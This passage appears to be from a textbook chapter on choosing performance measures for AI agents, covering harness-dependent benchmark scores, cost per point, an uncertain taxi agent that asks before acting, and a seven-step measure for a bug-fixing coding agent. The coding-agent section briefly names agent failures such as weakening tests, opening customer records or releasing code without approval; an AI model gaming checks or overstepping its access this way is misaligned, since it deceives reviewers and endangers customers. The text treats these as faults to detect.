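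Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra's best score on that harness was 62.7%. This was still a very large improvement over Sol, but the other 37 points of Astra's 99.9% came from the harness and the effort setting.

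The comparison should include costs too. At every effort setting, the Provider Adapter scored higher and cost less, so a buyer free to use either harness can choose it without deciding what a point is worth. She does have to decide that when choosing between high and maximum effort on the Provider Adapter, because high effort scored 1.3 points more and cost $1,485 more, or about $1,140 per point. To use a measure of value minus cost, as with the crawlers, she would have to set a price per point. Because the difference in score is so small, she should also repeat the runs before paying for it.

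### When the designer can't state the measure

So far we have assumed that a designer who knows what she wants can, with some care, give the agent a complete and correct measure. The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* drops this assumption and proposes agents that stay uncertain about the measure. Such an agent has a reason to ask before acting, to watch how people respond and to let them stop it.

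For example, a taxi could take a bumpy shortcut, which is worth 10 points to a passenger in a hurry but -30 to one who gets carsick. The taxi assigns probability p to the passenger welcoming the shortcut. Asking first subtracts 1 point, and if the answer is no, the taxi stays on the main road, which is worth 0.

- If it takes the shortcut without asking, it expects 10p − 30(1 − p) points.
- If it asks and follows the answer, it expects 10p − 1 points.

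With p at 0.8, taking the shortcut is worth 2 points and asking is worth 7, so the taxi asks. A taxi that was certain its passengers only wanted speed would never ask. In this example, asking is the best choice whenever p is between 0.1 and about 0.97.

The main objection is that the agent must still interpret what people do, and its designer can get that wrong too. Suppose the taxi starts with p at 0.8 and takes the shortcut once with a passenger who says nothing. Its designer assumed that nine out of ten passengers who hate bumps would complain, and that the others never would. After one silent trip, the taxi raises p to 0.976 and stops asking. If only one in ten passengers who hate bumps would complain, because most are too polite, p should have risen only to 0.816. The taxi is now too confident, and further silence will raise p even more.

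The uncertainty therefore protects people only while it lasts. The designer no longer has to state the whole measure, but she has to state how people's behaviour reveals it, which may be no easier. Asking also fails when people don't know what they want or answer carelessly. Even so, an agent that asks too often usually does less harm than one that never asks. The designer can reduce the danger by requiring the agent to get permission for some acts, however confident it is.

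### Choosing a measure for a coding agent

Suppose a company wants an agent to fix bugs in its payment software. Its engineers could choose a measure in seven steps.

1. **Describe the task.** They list the code the agent may change, the tools and information it has, and the people who will review its work. They also fix the harness, because a different one would make it a different agent.
2. **Name the state they want.** Customers should be able to pay, and the bug should stay fixed. The engineers count bugs that don't return within 30 days, and ignore commits and lines of code.
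3. **Set limits.** A fix counts as a failure if the agent weakened a test, opened customer records or released code without approval. They keep some tests hidden and read a sample of the runs to enforce this.
4. **Price the rest.** They decide that a fix is worth $100 and a minute of a reviewer's time costs $1.
5. **Weight the tasks.** They draw test bugs from last year's reports in the proportions in which they occurred, and keep separate scores for rare but serious ones.
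6. **Repeat the runs.** The agent attempts each bug five times. The engineers record both its average and the share of bugs it fixes every time, and they require more of the second if nobody will review the work.
7. **Leave room for doubt.** The agent can ask when a report is ambiguous, and the engineers revisit the measure after a month with the people who handle customers' complaints.

The best agent for the company can depend on the prices it uses. Suppose a fix is worth $100 and review costs $60 an hour. Agent X appears to fix 86 out of 100 bugs but breaks a limit on six of them, leaving 80 acceptable fixes. Each attempt costs $5 to run and takes 30 minutes to review. Agent Y fixes 70 without breaking any limits, at $2 and 10 minutes per attempt. X is worth $8,000 − $3,500 = $4,500 and Y is worth $7,000 − $1,200 = $5,800, so the company should choose Y. If a fix were worth more than $230,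 the company should choose X, provided it can reliably catch the six bad fixes before they reach customers.
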